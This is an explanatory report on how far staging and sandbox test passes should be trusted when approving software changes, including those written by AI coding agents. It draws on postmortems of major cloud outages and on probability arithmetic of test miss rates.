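# How much sandbox results should count when approving AI-generated software changes

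## Staging, approval and AI-generated changes

Production is the live computer system that real users depend on. A sandbox is any isolated environment where a software change can run without affecting production. A staging environment is a sandbox that engineers build to resemble production and use for a change's last test before release. A sandbox pass means that a change ran in a sandbox and failed none of the checks there.

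Companies have long treated a sandbox pass as a reason to release a change. They still do now that AI systems write much of their software, and the AI system has often run the first tests itself before any person sees the change. How much a pass should count depends on what problems the sandbox could have revealed and on what happens to the change afterwards.

### One change on its way to users

Suppose an engineer at an online shop rewrites the formula for delivery charges. She tries it on her own machine and submits a pull request, a proposal to merge her edits into the shared code. Colleagues can read the edits line by line. The next steps vary by company. One of the fullest public accounts is a 2020 article by Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which AWS (2021) submitted to the US standards agency NIST.

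Code review comes first there. A member of the same team must read and approve the change, and the pipeline, the chain of automated steps that carries changes to production, blocks anything that nobody has reviewed. A reviewer can spot missing tests or faulty reasoning, such as a new formula that ignores overseas orders. Reviewers also ask whether the team could perform a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. A sample checklist in the article also includes questions about whether the existing alarms will cover the change and whether it will set any of them off.

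The next checks are automated. Unit tests check small pieces of the code in isolation. AWS runs them without network access, so code that would normally request a parcel's weight from another service gets a scripted response instead. Scripted responses make it easy to test rare events, such as an error from the other service. But they also reflect the programmer's assumptions about how that service behaves, so a unit test can pass even when those assumptions are wrong.

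Staging tests those assumptions because the change calls real services there. AWS uses several pre-production environments in a row. In the InfoQ podcast interview *Clare Liguori on Automating Safe and “Hands-Off” Deployments at AWS*, Liguori explained their uses: "alpha" runs simple checks on the one service that changed, "beta" runs all of a team's services together, and "gamma" resembles production as closely as the team can manage, including alarms with the same thresholds. Every change goes through the full set of integration tests (tests of whole tasks across connected services), since an edit to the storage layer can alter a feature that nobody meant to touch. Some teams add a fuzz test, which feeds the service large numbers of generated inputs, or a short test under heavy load. In gamma, the pipeline also installs the new version on a single machine and runs it beside the old one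 for perhaps half an hour, which catches new code that writes data in a format the old code cannot read.

Where human approval falls in this order determines whether a person can weigh the sandbox results. In Liguori's article, code review is the last human decision. The reviewer approves the change before it reaches alpha, beta or gamma, and each pass then moves it to the next stage automatically. A reference pipeline that AWS publishes for its customers instead puts a manual approval between gamma and production, so the approver has the staging result. When approval is automatic, under a rule that may have been written months earlier, nobody weighs the sandbox pass before the change reaches its first live machine.

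Most large services then begin with a canary release, in which they release the change to a small part of production and compare its behaviour, usually error rates and response times, with the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running reliable services, explains that even a fully automated process cannot find every defect before real traffic arrives. At AWS the canary is typically one machine, or a similarly small unit, that serves at most a tenth of the requests in its region. If an alarm goes off, the deployment system rolls the change back, often before the engineer on call starts work on the problem. A canary reveals only the faults that its share of the traffic triggers while it runs.

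AWS carries out the full release in waves, starting with a quiet region, then a busy one where customers will probably use all the new code, and then several regions at a time. The pipeline waits at least an hour after each single-machine stage and at least twelve hours after the first region, because some faults build up slowly. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. The delay limits the blast radius, which is how many users or systems a failure can reach before someone or something stops it. It also guards against common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a fault or trigger.

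### Code, configuration and infrastructure

The delivery formula is a change to code, the instructions that make up a program. Changes to the other parts of a system can do as much damage:

- A code change alters what the program does: the shop now charges for delivery by weight.
- A configuration change alters a value that the running program reads: each customer may now send 200 requests a minute, up from 100.
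- An infrastructure change alters the machines, networks or storage underneath: the order database moves to larger servers.

AWS has traditionally given each type of change its own pipeline with much the same safeguards, reasoning that a bad setting can hurt production as badly as bad code. Liguori told InfoQ that the boundaries between these types are blurring because engineers now often deliver application code through the same templates that define the infrastructure.

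Elsewhere, configuration changes have often been released faster and with fewer safeguards than new software. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan that followed two large outages, describes how this worked at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. New software went first to the company's own employees and then to growing percentages of customers, and the system could reverse it automatically. Configuration went through a separate system that reached 90% of the servers within seconds. Cloudflare wanted that speed for security work, because the operators of malicious bots keep changing their methods and attackers move quickly once a new vulnerability is public. But a wrong value could spread across the network before anybody noticed it, and both outages began that way. The company concluded that near-instant release is useful but "rarely necessary".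 By spring 2026, it had moved most of its internal configuration changes to gradual release, with health checks and automatic rollback.

Apart from urgent changes, some configuration bypasses the canary because of where it is stored. A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off. AWS guidance recommends flags as a way to lower risk, because a team can install the software with the new feature off, turn it on later, and turn it off again without a rollback. GitLab, which hosts other organisations' code, keeps its flags in a database that the canary and the main system share. According to GitLab's *Environments Canary Stage*, an engineer who switches a flag in the normal way therefore changes both at once. The code behind the flag may have gone through a careful canary release, but with the feature off.

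In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the blogger paddo (2026) generalises from cases like these that the fastest ways to change a live system usually lie outside the code pipeline, where more people can use them and fewer people review the result. This is a judgement based on a handful of postmortems (organisations' written accounts of incidents, their causes and the planned repairs), not a measurement. Cloudflare's history fits the rule, but the AWS pipelines are a counterexample. They suggest that companies choose to allow the fast route and can reverse that choice.

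### What a staging environment leaves out

For all three types of change, a pass describes what happened in the copy. The copy can differ from production in many ways:

- Staging usually has a fraction of production's machines, so limits that only a very large system reaches stay out of sight.
- Production hardware varies in age, speed and how heavily other programs are using it, and a few staging machines cannot show that variety.
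- Scripted requests stand in for users, who arrive in greater numbers and do things that nobody thought to script.
- Test data tends to be smaller and tidier than the records that customers have built up over years.
- Production may run old and new software versions side by side while other teams keep releasing theirs, so the exact combination that passed may never exist there.
- Connected services, such as a payment company's, may be simulations or test versions that respond differently from the real ones.
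- A staging run lasts minutes or hours, whereas some faults need weeks of operation or a particular date on the calendar.

A latent defect is a fault already in production that does no harm until particular conditions occur. Because conditions change over time, it can pass every step above and still cause trouble long afterwards. The change that triggers it may itself contain no mistake.

How much this undermines a staging pass depends on the system. *Testing in production*, a 2017 essay, argues that many systems are too big and expensive to copy, and that even a perfect replay of yesterday's traffic could not predict tomorrow's. It adds that every release tries out a combination of code, software and environment that has never existed before. The argument is persuasive for systems as large as the essay's examples, Facebook and the national electrical grid. Liguori's remark to InfoQ that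 some AWS teams struggle to generate enough load before release also supports it. It is weaker for an internal booking tool with forty users, which a company might copy almost entirely. An approver who knows only that a change passed in staging cannot tell which case applies.

### How AI agents write and submit changes

An AI programming agent is a language model that can use tools to read and edit files, run commands and act on the output. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes how one such agent works. When a user types a request, the service loads the user's code into a separate cloud sandbox. The agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. OpenAI trained the underlying model to keep running tests until it gets a passing result. At launch, a task took between one and thirty minutes. The agent then saves its edits and cites the logs and test outputs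 as evidence. The user can review them, ask for revisions or open a pull request. From there, the change can follow the same path as the delivery formula.

The sandbox in this cycle is usually much barer than a staging environment. According to a safety document from OpenAI, the user decides which tools, settings and supporting software the container holds. When the agent was first released, internet access was turned off before it started work, so it could not call outside services. Since June 2025, users have been able to give it internet access. A pass from such a container may mean that the unit tests succeeded on one machine, with no real traffic and no older version running alongside. A pass in an environment like AWS's gamma covers far more, but the approver can see the same green tick for both.

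Like human programmers, an agent revises its code and reruns the tests until they pass, but it can repeat this cycle many times in a few minutes. Because it stops when the tests pass, they help to shape the change they are supposed to check. OpenAI told users that it was still essential to review and validate all the agent's code by hand before using it.

That advice now applies to most of the code at some companies. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported a figure from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus: Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. The prospectus does not define a contribution or give the share of this code that reaches production without human edits, so the figure does not show how closely people check the code. Anthropic is an extreme case, but AI also writes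 much of the code at Google. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI share of submitted code with a traceable origin there rose from about 29% to 69% in a year.

People have moved towards directing and reviewing. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic in August. The company classed about a quarter of its model research and development as work that Claude "leads", meaning Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. AI also does some of the reviewing. At Cloudflare, an AI reviewer compares changes with the company's engineering rules, and any change that seems to break one needs an additional review by a person.

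Whoever approves a change needs to keep out harmful ones, meaning changes that would cause an incident if released to all of production. The sandbox passes some of these harmful changes, and the share it passes is its miss rate. Approvers rarely know that rate when they see a pass. How confident should a pass make them that the change is safe to release, and what else should they ask for?

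## Outages caused by changes that had passed their tests

Some changes have passed every test and still caused large outages, and the postmortems usually explain what the tests lacked. A recent case is the outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 in Microsoft 365, a package of online office services that includes Exchange Online for email and Teams for meetings. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report, puts the disruption at 23 hours and 50 minutes.

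### The Microsoft 365 outage

Connections to Exchange Online and many of the other services pass through a layer of servers that Microsoft calls the network gateway. In July 2026 the company installed a Windows fix it had written only for those servers. The fix passed its load tests, in which engineers send a system heavy artificial traffic. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

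*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes a latent defect in new code, based on Microsoft's preliminary report. Under load, the code caused lock contention, which occurs when many tasks need the same shared data but only one can use it at a time. The contention used up a server's processing power and memory. The load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, but contention was worse on newer machines because more cores run more tasks at the same time.

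As a made-up example, suppose each request needs the lock for 2% of the time it occupies a core. At full load, a 16-core server needs the lock for 16 × 2% = 32% of the time, so requests rarely wait long. A 64-core server would need it for 128% of the time, which is impossible. The larger server can keep up at half load, where it needs the lock for 64% of the time, but it reaches the lock's limit at about 78% load. Above that, requests arrive faster than the server can finish them, and the waiting ones pile up in memory. The 16-core server never reaches the lock's limit, however much traffic the testers send.

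So a tougher load test on the same hardware might have passed too. A more powerful machine is a harder test for lock contention, so software that runs well on a slow server may still run badly on a fast one, although a weaker machine is the stricter test for a program that simply needs too much memory.

Three conditions coincided on 12 November. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that about 15 hours before the outage, a fairly routine automatic transfer had moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that Exchange Online uses. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, according to the preliminary report. North American traffic then rose towards its daily peak, and the failures began at 16:20 UTC (11:20 a.m. in New York).

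The same invented server shows why it took more than one of these conditions. Say the 64-core servers normally peak at 60% load:

- With 14% of the servers missing, load on the others rises to 60 ÷ 0.86, or about 70%.
- With every server present but Teams adding eight percentage points, load rises to 68%.
- With both, it rises to 68 ÷ 0.86, or about 79%, just past the limit.

When a production gateway server stopped responding, the service moved its traffic to servers that were still responding, as designed. Those servers were running the same defective code and now had more traffic to handle, so they stopped too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. The safeguards meant to confine the failure to one region also failed.

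Microsoft's two reports give different causes for the missing capacity. The preliminary report, dated 15 November, attributed it to an unrelated fault from the day before. The final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes it to planned maintenance. The final report should take precedence because Microsoft had five more days to investigate and issued it as a replacement.

The correction also makes the outage look more preventable, because a company knows in advance that it will take servers out for maintenance and can run a load test with that many missing, whereas it can't schedule an unrelated fault. In the final report, Microsoft also states that the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect, which means the load tests had missed part of the system's normal operating range. This statement is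 easier to believe because it reflects badly on Microsoft's own testing.

Microsoft ruled out AI involvement in the outage.

### A staging cluster that was too small

OpenAI's staging environment did not reproduce the size of its live systems. On 11 December 2024, all of the company's services, including ChatGPT, failed or ran badly for more than four hours. OpenAI runs them on Kubernetes, which groups machines into clusters and manages the programs on them. In each cluster, a data plane does the work for users and a control plane administers the cluster. The company's postmortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, traces the failure to a new telemetry service, which OpenAI had introduced to collect measurements of the control plane and make its systems more reliable.

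The new service's configuration made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and the work needed to handle each request grew with the size of the cluster. If the work per request is proportional to the number of machines, the total load rises with the square of that number. A cluster with 100 times as many machines would then put 10,000 times as much load on its control plane. According to the postmortem, the affected clusters had thousands of machines, but it doesn't give the size of the staging cluster.

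On 10 December, engineers installed the telemetry service in staging, where it worked as expected. They also checked processor and memory use in every cluster, because they mainly worried that the service would consume too much of both. Nobody assessed the load on the servers that handle requests to the control plane, and those servers failed.

A delay then hid the failure while the release continued. Programs in a cluster find one another through DNS, a directory of names and addresses, which depended on the control plane. Each machine kept a temporary copy of the directory, so programs could still find one another despite the control plane's problems until the copies expired, which happened over about 20 minutes. OpenAI took 29 minutes to apply the change to all its clusters, and the first alerts came 22 minutes after the release began. A check of users' services a few minutes into the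 release could have found nothing wrong, even in the largest cluster.

### Code that the tests never ran

On 19 July 2024, an update to the detection rules in CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The software runs deep inside Windows, where a crash can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike's tests could have caught the fault without extra machines.

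CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traces the fault to a version of the software from February. That version introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields. Each field holds a pattern that the program compares with a value from the computer it protects, but the code that gathered these values supplied only 20.

This did no harm as long as the last field held a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, because the program then did not need to read a 21st value. CrowdStrike's tests used a wildcard there. The first rules of this type that it sent to customers, in March and April, also did, and they worked. On 19 July the company released a rule with a specific pattern in the last field. The program tried to read the missing value, read past the end of the list into other memory, and crashed.

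An automatic validator had accepted the July rule, but the validator also assumed that 21 values would arrive. CrowdStrike explained in its preliminary review that it had trusted the rule enough to release it because a stress test in staging had succeeded in March, the validator had found no fault, and earlier rules of the same type had worked in production. None of these could have revealed the mismatch, so together they supported the July rule little more than any one of them did alone.

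Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 also began in code that had never run before. Requests to Google Cloud pass through Service Control, a program that checks whether the customer has permission and is within its quota. On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check. According to the company's incident report, engineers released the new version region by region and saw no problem. But the new check ran only if a certain kind of policy existed, and nobody had created one yet, so the staged release showed only that the older functions still worked.

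On 12 June Google added a policy of that kind to its databases with some fields unintentionally blank. Its systems copy policy data around the world within seconds. In each region the new code tried to read the blank fields and crashed, because the programmers had not written code to handle them.

Google concluded that staging would have caught the fault if engineers had put the new check behind a feature flag. The company normally turns flagged features on gradually, starting with internal projects, so a flag would at least have limited the damage. It is less certain that staging would have caught the fault, because someone would still have needed to load a policy with blank fields there. With a complete policy, the new code might have run and passed.

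### Two versions running together

Azure Front Door directs internet traffic to websites and online services, including many of Microsoft's own. It failed for a little over eight hours on 29 October 2025. According to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, the outage affected at least one airline, an airport and a large telecommunications company.

The early notices made the outage sound like a simple mistake, such as an engineer typing a wrong value. Microsoft's service notice, *MO1181369* (2025), gave a "problematic configuration change" as the preliminary cause. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice to its users, relayed Microsoft's confirmation that an inadvertent configuration change had set off the outage.

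Microsoft's later post-incident review describes a cause that was harder to test for. Azure Front Door has a control plane, which turns customers' settings into instructions for the servers that carry traffic. Two versions of the control plane software were in use at the time, and each processed part of a particular sequence of valid changes that customers made to their settings. The resulting instructions were incompatible with the software on the traffic servers, where they exposed a latent defect and caused crashes.

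Microsoft had tested the software before release but acknowledged that it had not tested every feature across different control plane versions. Mixed versions are normal during any gradual release, so releasing slowly as a precaution created a condition that the tests had not covered.

The company also had a safeguard in production. It released new settings in stages, and the servers in each stage had to pass health checks before the next stage could begin. But as at OpenAI, the checks ran too early to detect the harm, because the servers processed the faulty instructions in the background and crashed only after the checks had succeeded.

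### A file that nobody treated as a release

The fault behind Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 came from a database change and reached customers through a file. The outage is the weakest example in this section of a change that had passed its tests, because Cloudflare's postmortem does not describe any test of that file.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a website visitor is a person or a bot. The model reads a list of features, characteristics of a web request that help tell the two apart. A database query regenerated the file containing this list every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new file across its network.

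That morning, engineers were gradually changing access permissions in the database to make them safer and more precise. The new permissions gave the query access to a second set of tables with the same columns. Whoever wrote the query had assumed that it would have access to only one set, so it did not filter out duplicates. The file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The program that carries customers' traffic had a limit of 200 and no way to continue when a file exceeded it, so it crashed, and people trying to reach Cloudflare's customers saw error pages.

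Engineers were following good practice by releasing the permission change gradually, but the damage occurred in a different system, which received the file everywhere within minutes. At first the file alternated between good and bad, depending on whether the query ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. An engineer watching the database would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Cloudflare's remedies included treating its own generated files as cautiously as files from users.

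### Why the tests missed the faults

In each of the six cases, testing failed to prevent the outage for one of four main reasons: the sandbox lacked a condition present in production, the tests did not run the faulty code path, nobody had tried the combination that failed, or the change reached production through an untested route.

| Main reason for the miss | Outage | What had passed | What differed in production |
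|---|---|---|---|
| Condition absent | Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Load tests, then over three months of worldwide use | More processor cores, with heavier traffic and fewer servers |
| Condition absent | OpenAI, December 2024 | A run in a staging cluster, and checks of processor and memory use | Much larger clusters |
| Path not run | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A stress test, a validator and earlier rules of the same type | A specific pattern in a field that had always held a wildcard |
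| Path not run | Google Cloud, June 2025 | A region-by-region release of the new code | A policy that made the new code run, with blank fields |
| Combination not tried | Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Tests before release, and health checks at each stage | Valid settings processed by two control plane versions |
| Change outside the tested route | Cloudflare, November 2025 | No recorded test of the generated file | A database change that made the file exceed a limit |

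Several outages could fit in more than one row, so the table places each by the gap that someone would have had to close first. Microsoft's outage also required a combination of conditions, but the missing hardware explains why the load tests could not reveal it. CrowdStrike's rule and Google's policy spread worldwide faster than new software would have, so they too partly bypassed the tested route.

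In the Google and CrowdStrike cases, the release that set off the outage came well after the faulty code. Google's code had been in production for two weeks, and CrowdStrike had sent customers the first rules of the new type about four and a half months before the crash. At Microsoft, a change in load and capacity triggered the outage more than three months after the faulty update. Even a rollout spread over four or five business days, as AWS practices, would probably have ended before any of these faults appeared.

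The gap in time also makes it harder to decide which approval was the mistake. The person who approved Google's new quota check saw working software, and the person who added the policy two weeks later may have seen ordinary data. The first could have prevented the outage by asking what would happen when the new check ran, and the second by asking whether any code would read this data for the first time. An approver who considers only the latest change will miss the part of such a fault that lies in an earlier one.

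The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and they have reasons to present a failure as an unlucky coincidence. Early versions can also be wrong, as Microsoft's explanation of the lost capacity was. The companies' explanations of technical causes deserve more trust than their claims about what would have prevented the outages, because engineers can check a cause against logs and code but can only guess what would have happened otherwise.

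### Which faults a better sandbox could have caught

The CrowdStrike fault was the easiest to catch. One more test input, a rule with a specific pattern in the last field, would have exposed it on a single Windows machine, so the sandbox did not need to resemble production more closely. An automatic comparison of the number of fields with the number of values would also have found the mismatch, without running anything.

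Google's fault would have been nearly as easy to catch. An engineer could have created a policy of the new kind, left some fields blank and watched the program crash in a small test environment. Testers routinely try incomplete data, and the fuzz tests that some AWS teams run produce plenty of it. But a fuzz test would have missed the fault if it sent strange customer requests and never put strange policies in the policy database.

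A staging cluster with thousands of machines is expensive, but tests on two small clusters of different sizes might have given OpenAI enough warning. If the control plane's load quadruples when the number of machines doubles, engineers can predict trouble in a large cluster without building one. OpenAI would have had to measure that load, but its checks before release covered only processor and memory use.

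Microsoft would probably have exposed the contention by load-testing its newest gateway servers under heavy enough traffic. Office Watch reported that the lab traffic also differed from real traffic, so using the newest servers might not have been enough on its own. The test could have been fairly small, because one overloaded server can reveal the defect, though it takes many to show how the failure spreads. The triggering conditions were within the normal range, so the engineers could have chosen them without imagining a disaster.

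It is less clear that a sandbox would have caught the Azure Front Door failure. A better one would have improved Microsoft's chances, but would not have come close to guaranteeing it. It could have run two control plane versions together, which Microsoft identified as a gap in its testing. But the failure also needed a specific sequence of customer settings, and the test had to continue until the delayed crash. A system with 20 on/off settings has more than a million combinations, even ignoring the order in which customers change them. At one test an hour, trying them all would take about 120 years.

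Cloudflare could have caught its fault by running the database, the query and the traffic program together in one sandbox and then changing the permissions. All the parts existed, and the failure would have appeared as soon as the query produced a new file. But nobody testing a database permission had an obvious reason to include a program for detecting bots. Checking the finished file just before it went out to the network would have been simpler, and would also have caught files that were oversized for other reasons.

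By this assessment, better tests would very likely have caught the CrowdStrike and Google faults with little effort. They would probably have caught OpenAI's and Microsoft's with more effort, and perhaps the other two. That is more hopeful than the outages first suggest, but hindsight makes the right tests look easier to choose than they were. Everyone knows after a failure which field to fill in and which two versions to run, but beforehand an engineer has to choose among thousands of plausible tests, most of which would find nothing. Postmortems also cover only failures, so they cannot show how often a passing result was right.

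### Whether it matters who wrote the change

AI did not write these changes. Microsoft explicitly denied that AI-written code was to blame, and the other companies' postmortems do not attribute any of the faults to it. The six outages therefore provide no evidence about whether AI writes more or less dangerous changes than people do.

These outages are still relevant to AI-written changes, because a sandbox runs code the same way whoever wrote it. If an AI agent had written identical code for Microsoft's July update, the load tests would still have passed on machines with few cores, and the gateway servers would still have failed under the November load. The same is true of OpenAI's telemetry configuration and Google's quota check. In each case, the pass was misleading because the test differed from production in a way that existed before anyone wrote the change.

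Whether a person or an AI agent writes a change can matter earlier, when deciding what to write and test. An experienced engineer at Microsoft might have remembered that the newest gateway servers have many more cores and asked for a test on one. An AI agent that can see only the code would lack this information unless someone had written it down. But an agent may be more patient than a person about trying blank fields or counting inputs. The outages don't show which effect is larger.

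The value of an agent's own tests also depends on where it runs them. OpenAI's telemetry service could have passed every test in the kind of container that Codex works in, because a single machine has no large cluster for the service to overload.

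## How much a sandbox pass should lower the estimated risk

The useful comparison is between the risk before a sandbox pass and the risk after it. An approver can't work out how far to discount a pass from six misleading ones, or from the sandbox's overall record. Most changes are harmless, so most passes would be correct even if the sandbox never caught anything.

How much a sandbox pass should lower the estimated risk depends on the prior risk, r (the estimated chance, before testing, that a change is harmful), and the sandbox's miss rate, m.

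### The calculation

At a prior risk of 2%, 10,000 changes would include 200 harmful ones and 9,800 harmless ones. If all the harmless changes pass and the sandbox misses half of the harmful ones, 9,900 changes pass and 100 of them are harmful, or about 1%. If it misses only a tenth of the harmful ones, 9,820 pass and 20 of them are harmful, or about 0.2%.

The same steps work for any values. Harmful changes that pass make up a share rm of all changes, and harmless ones make up 1 − r. The risk after a pass is the harmful share of everything that passed:

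risk after a pass = rm / (rm + 1 − r)

When r is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the result is close to r × m. A sandbox that misses half the harmful changes therefore roughly halves a small risk.

| Prior risk | Risk after a pass if m = 90% | If m = 50% | If m = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% |

A change with a 20% prior risk still has a 2.4% risk after passing a good sandbox, slightly more than the 2% risk of a typical untested change. A pass can therefore be enough to justify releasing one change but not another.

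Real sandboxes also reject some harmless changes, often because a test is unreliable. This makes a pass slightly less reassuring, because harmless changes make up a smaller share of those that pass. If one harmless change in ten fails, the 1.0% in the middle of the table becomes 1.1%. This effect is small enough to ignore in most decisions, but an error in m is not.

### Harm that the sandbox cannot produce

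If a sandbox cannot produce a certain kind of harm, every change that would do that harm passes, so m is 100%. The formula then gives r / (r + 1 − r) = r, so a pass does not lower the estimated risk of that harm. For example, OpenAI's staging cluster was too small to reveal an overload that occurred only in very large clusters.

Most changes can go wrong in several ways, and a pass is evidence about only some of them. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 changes are harmful, that 80 of those do damage only under a condition the sandbox lacks, and that the sandbox catches the other 120. After a pass, the risk is 80 in 9,880, or 0.81%. Better checks cannot reduce it further unless someone also adds the missing condition. The risk from that condition rises slightly, from 0.80% before the test to 0.81% after it, because the sandbox removes only the other harmful changes from the pool.

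The overall miss rate in this example is 80 out of 200, or 40%, but that average may not fit any particular change. An edit to the text of an error message probably can't do much harm that the sandbox would miss. An edit to the number of connections each server can open may be dangerous mostly at full load, so its miss rate could be close to 100%. An approver should use the rate for changes of the same kind, or at least adjust the average in the right direction.

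### Running the same test again

A sandbox run can miss a fault by chance. For example, a fault may appear only when two operations overlap by a few milliseconds, and they may not overlap on a given run. Repeating the run gives the fault another chance to appear, but no number of runs will reveal a fault that requires a condition the sandbox lacks.

Suppose now that the sandbox has only a 50% chance of catching each of the 120 changes on any one run, and still cannot catch the other 80. The risk is 1.41% after one clean run, 1.11% after two, 0.85% after five and 0.81% after ten, and more runs barely lower it. A single run misses 140 of the 200 changes on average, or 70%. If the ten runs were treated as independent evidence, the chance of missing a faulty change every time would be 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. That would imply a remaining risk of 0.06%, when the true figure is about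 14 times as high.

How much it helps to repeat a test depends on how many faults involve chance. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used programs for storing and processing data, most of which run across many machines. They judged 147 of the failures (74%) to be deterministic, meaning that the right sequence of events always produces them. A test that leaves out that sequence will miss the failure however many times it is run. Timing mattered in most of the other 51, so repeating a test might have exposed some of them. In 27 of the 51, though, a tester could control at least part of the timing and would do better to vary it on purpose.

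After a few clean runs, an approver learns more from a test with different data, load, hardware or order of events than from repeating the same test.

### What many clean runs can show

Varied runs do add up, and a simple rule gives the most they can show. Suppose each run has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that fits reasonably well with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

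(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, n runs would all pass less than one time in twenty.

After 3,000 clean test orders, the delivery-charge program from the first section probably fails on fewer than one order in 1,000. For a shop with a million orders a month, that could still mean up to 1,000 failures a month.

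The rule also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of what happens in production. If all 3,000 test orders are domestic, but 2% of real customers live overseas and the new formula fails for all overseas customers, the true failure rate is 2%, or 20 times the limit the rule gives. Repeating one scripted order 3,000 times also doesn't count as 3,000 runs, and if the program is deterministic, it counts as closer to one.

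Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what these limits mean for software on which lives depend. They described the requirement for civil aircraft as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Using a method that begins with no knowledge of the failure rate, they found that software which has run for a time t₀ without failing has this chance of lasting a further time t:

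t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for some time without failing therefore has a one-half chance of running that long again without failing. Engineers would have to watch the software run perfectly for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it would run another billion hours without failure.

Applied to an ordinary release, the same formula gives a new version only a 4% chance of surviving its first 12 hours in production after a clean half-hour in staging. No experienced engineer would believe that about a routine change. The formula assumes no prior knowledge, but engineers have seen hundreds of similar changes do no harm. Most of their confidence comes from that record, which gives them a low r, and the half-hour adds a little to it. If the record doesn't apply to the new change, the half-hour is much weaker support than it seemed.

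A good record also gives only limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If we again assume no prior knowledge, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 50 harmless changes in a row, the chance that the next one is harmless is therefore 51/52, which leaves a risk of about 2%. This calculation assumes that the new change comes from the same population as the earlier ones, and they pointed out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. In their analysis, combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

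Testing also becomes less productive as it goes on. Littlewood and Strigini analysed one set of test data in which engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester can ignore such a fault on one machine, but it would cause about 20 errors a year across 100,000 machines.

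Few online services need the reliability of an aircraft, but the limits that Littlewood and Strigini found matter more for the largest services than for a shop's delivery charges. In *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, an article by Wang, Bansal and colleagues, the Microsoft engineer Jim Kleewein wrote that "one in a billion" events are commonplace across Microsoft 365, which handles billions of transactions a second. By the rule of three, showing that a failure is rarer than one in a billion takes three billion realistic requests without a failure. A staging environment that handles 1,000 requests a second would need about five weeks to process them. Live traffic at Microsoft 365's scale supplies that many within seconds, which is one reason to follow a sandbox pass with a canary release.

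### Bugs that testers could have caught

The formula is accurate only if the value of m is accurate. There is a lot of research on real bugs and incidents, but most of it does not measure m.

*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing* (2026) comes closest to counting both the bugs that developers caught and those they missed. It covers 193,520 defect reports from open-source projects written in C, C++ and Java, of which 7,128 (3.7%) concern defects found after release. That percentage is a poor estimate of how often testing misses defects, for several reasons. Many of the earlier defects may have been found through code review or ordinary use by developers rather than testing. The data omit defects that nobody has found yet and those that a programmer fixed without filing a report. The researchers also left out every report that their automatic rules could not classify. In a manual check of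 400 reports, 12 were in the wrong group. That 3% error rate is good for such a method, but 3% of the whole collection is about 5,800 reports, compared with 7,128 in the group of escaped defects.

Yuan and colleagues took a different approach, starting from failures that had escaped and working out what it would take to reproduce them. Their results are encouraging:

- A unit test could reproduce 77% of the 198 failures.
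- Three machines or fewer were enough for 98%.
- 90% needed no more than three input events, such as starting a service or losing contact with a machine.

Yuan and colleagues looked most closely at 48 catastrophic failures, which had affected all or most users. In 92% of these, the software correctly detected a minor error, but the code for handling that error made things worse. Some of this code was unfinished. One cluster of 4,000 machines hung because the error-handling code contained only a log message and a "TODO" note. The researchers concluded that simple tests of the error-handling code could have detected the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

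But none of these percentages measures how often tests catch harmful changes. Every failure in the sample had escaped the original tests, so their miss rate within the sample was 100%. Developers of these programs already used unit tests, tools that search code for known mistakes, and in some cases deliberate injection of errors. Yuan and colleagues thought that the failures they studied were probably the ones such tools had missed. The 77% is the share of failures that a unit test could reproduce once somebody knew which events to include and in what order.

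Finding that sequence beforehand is much harder. 77% of the failures required more than one event, and in most of those the order mattered. Their classification has nine types of event, which gives 729 sequences of three. If each type has 100 variants (which file, which machine, which setting), there are 729 million. Nobody may think to write a test of the right sequence, even if it would take only seconds to run.

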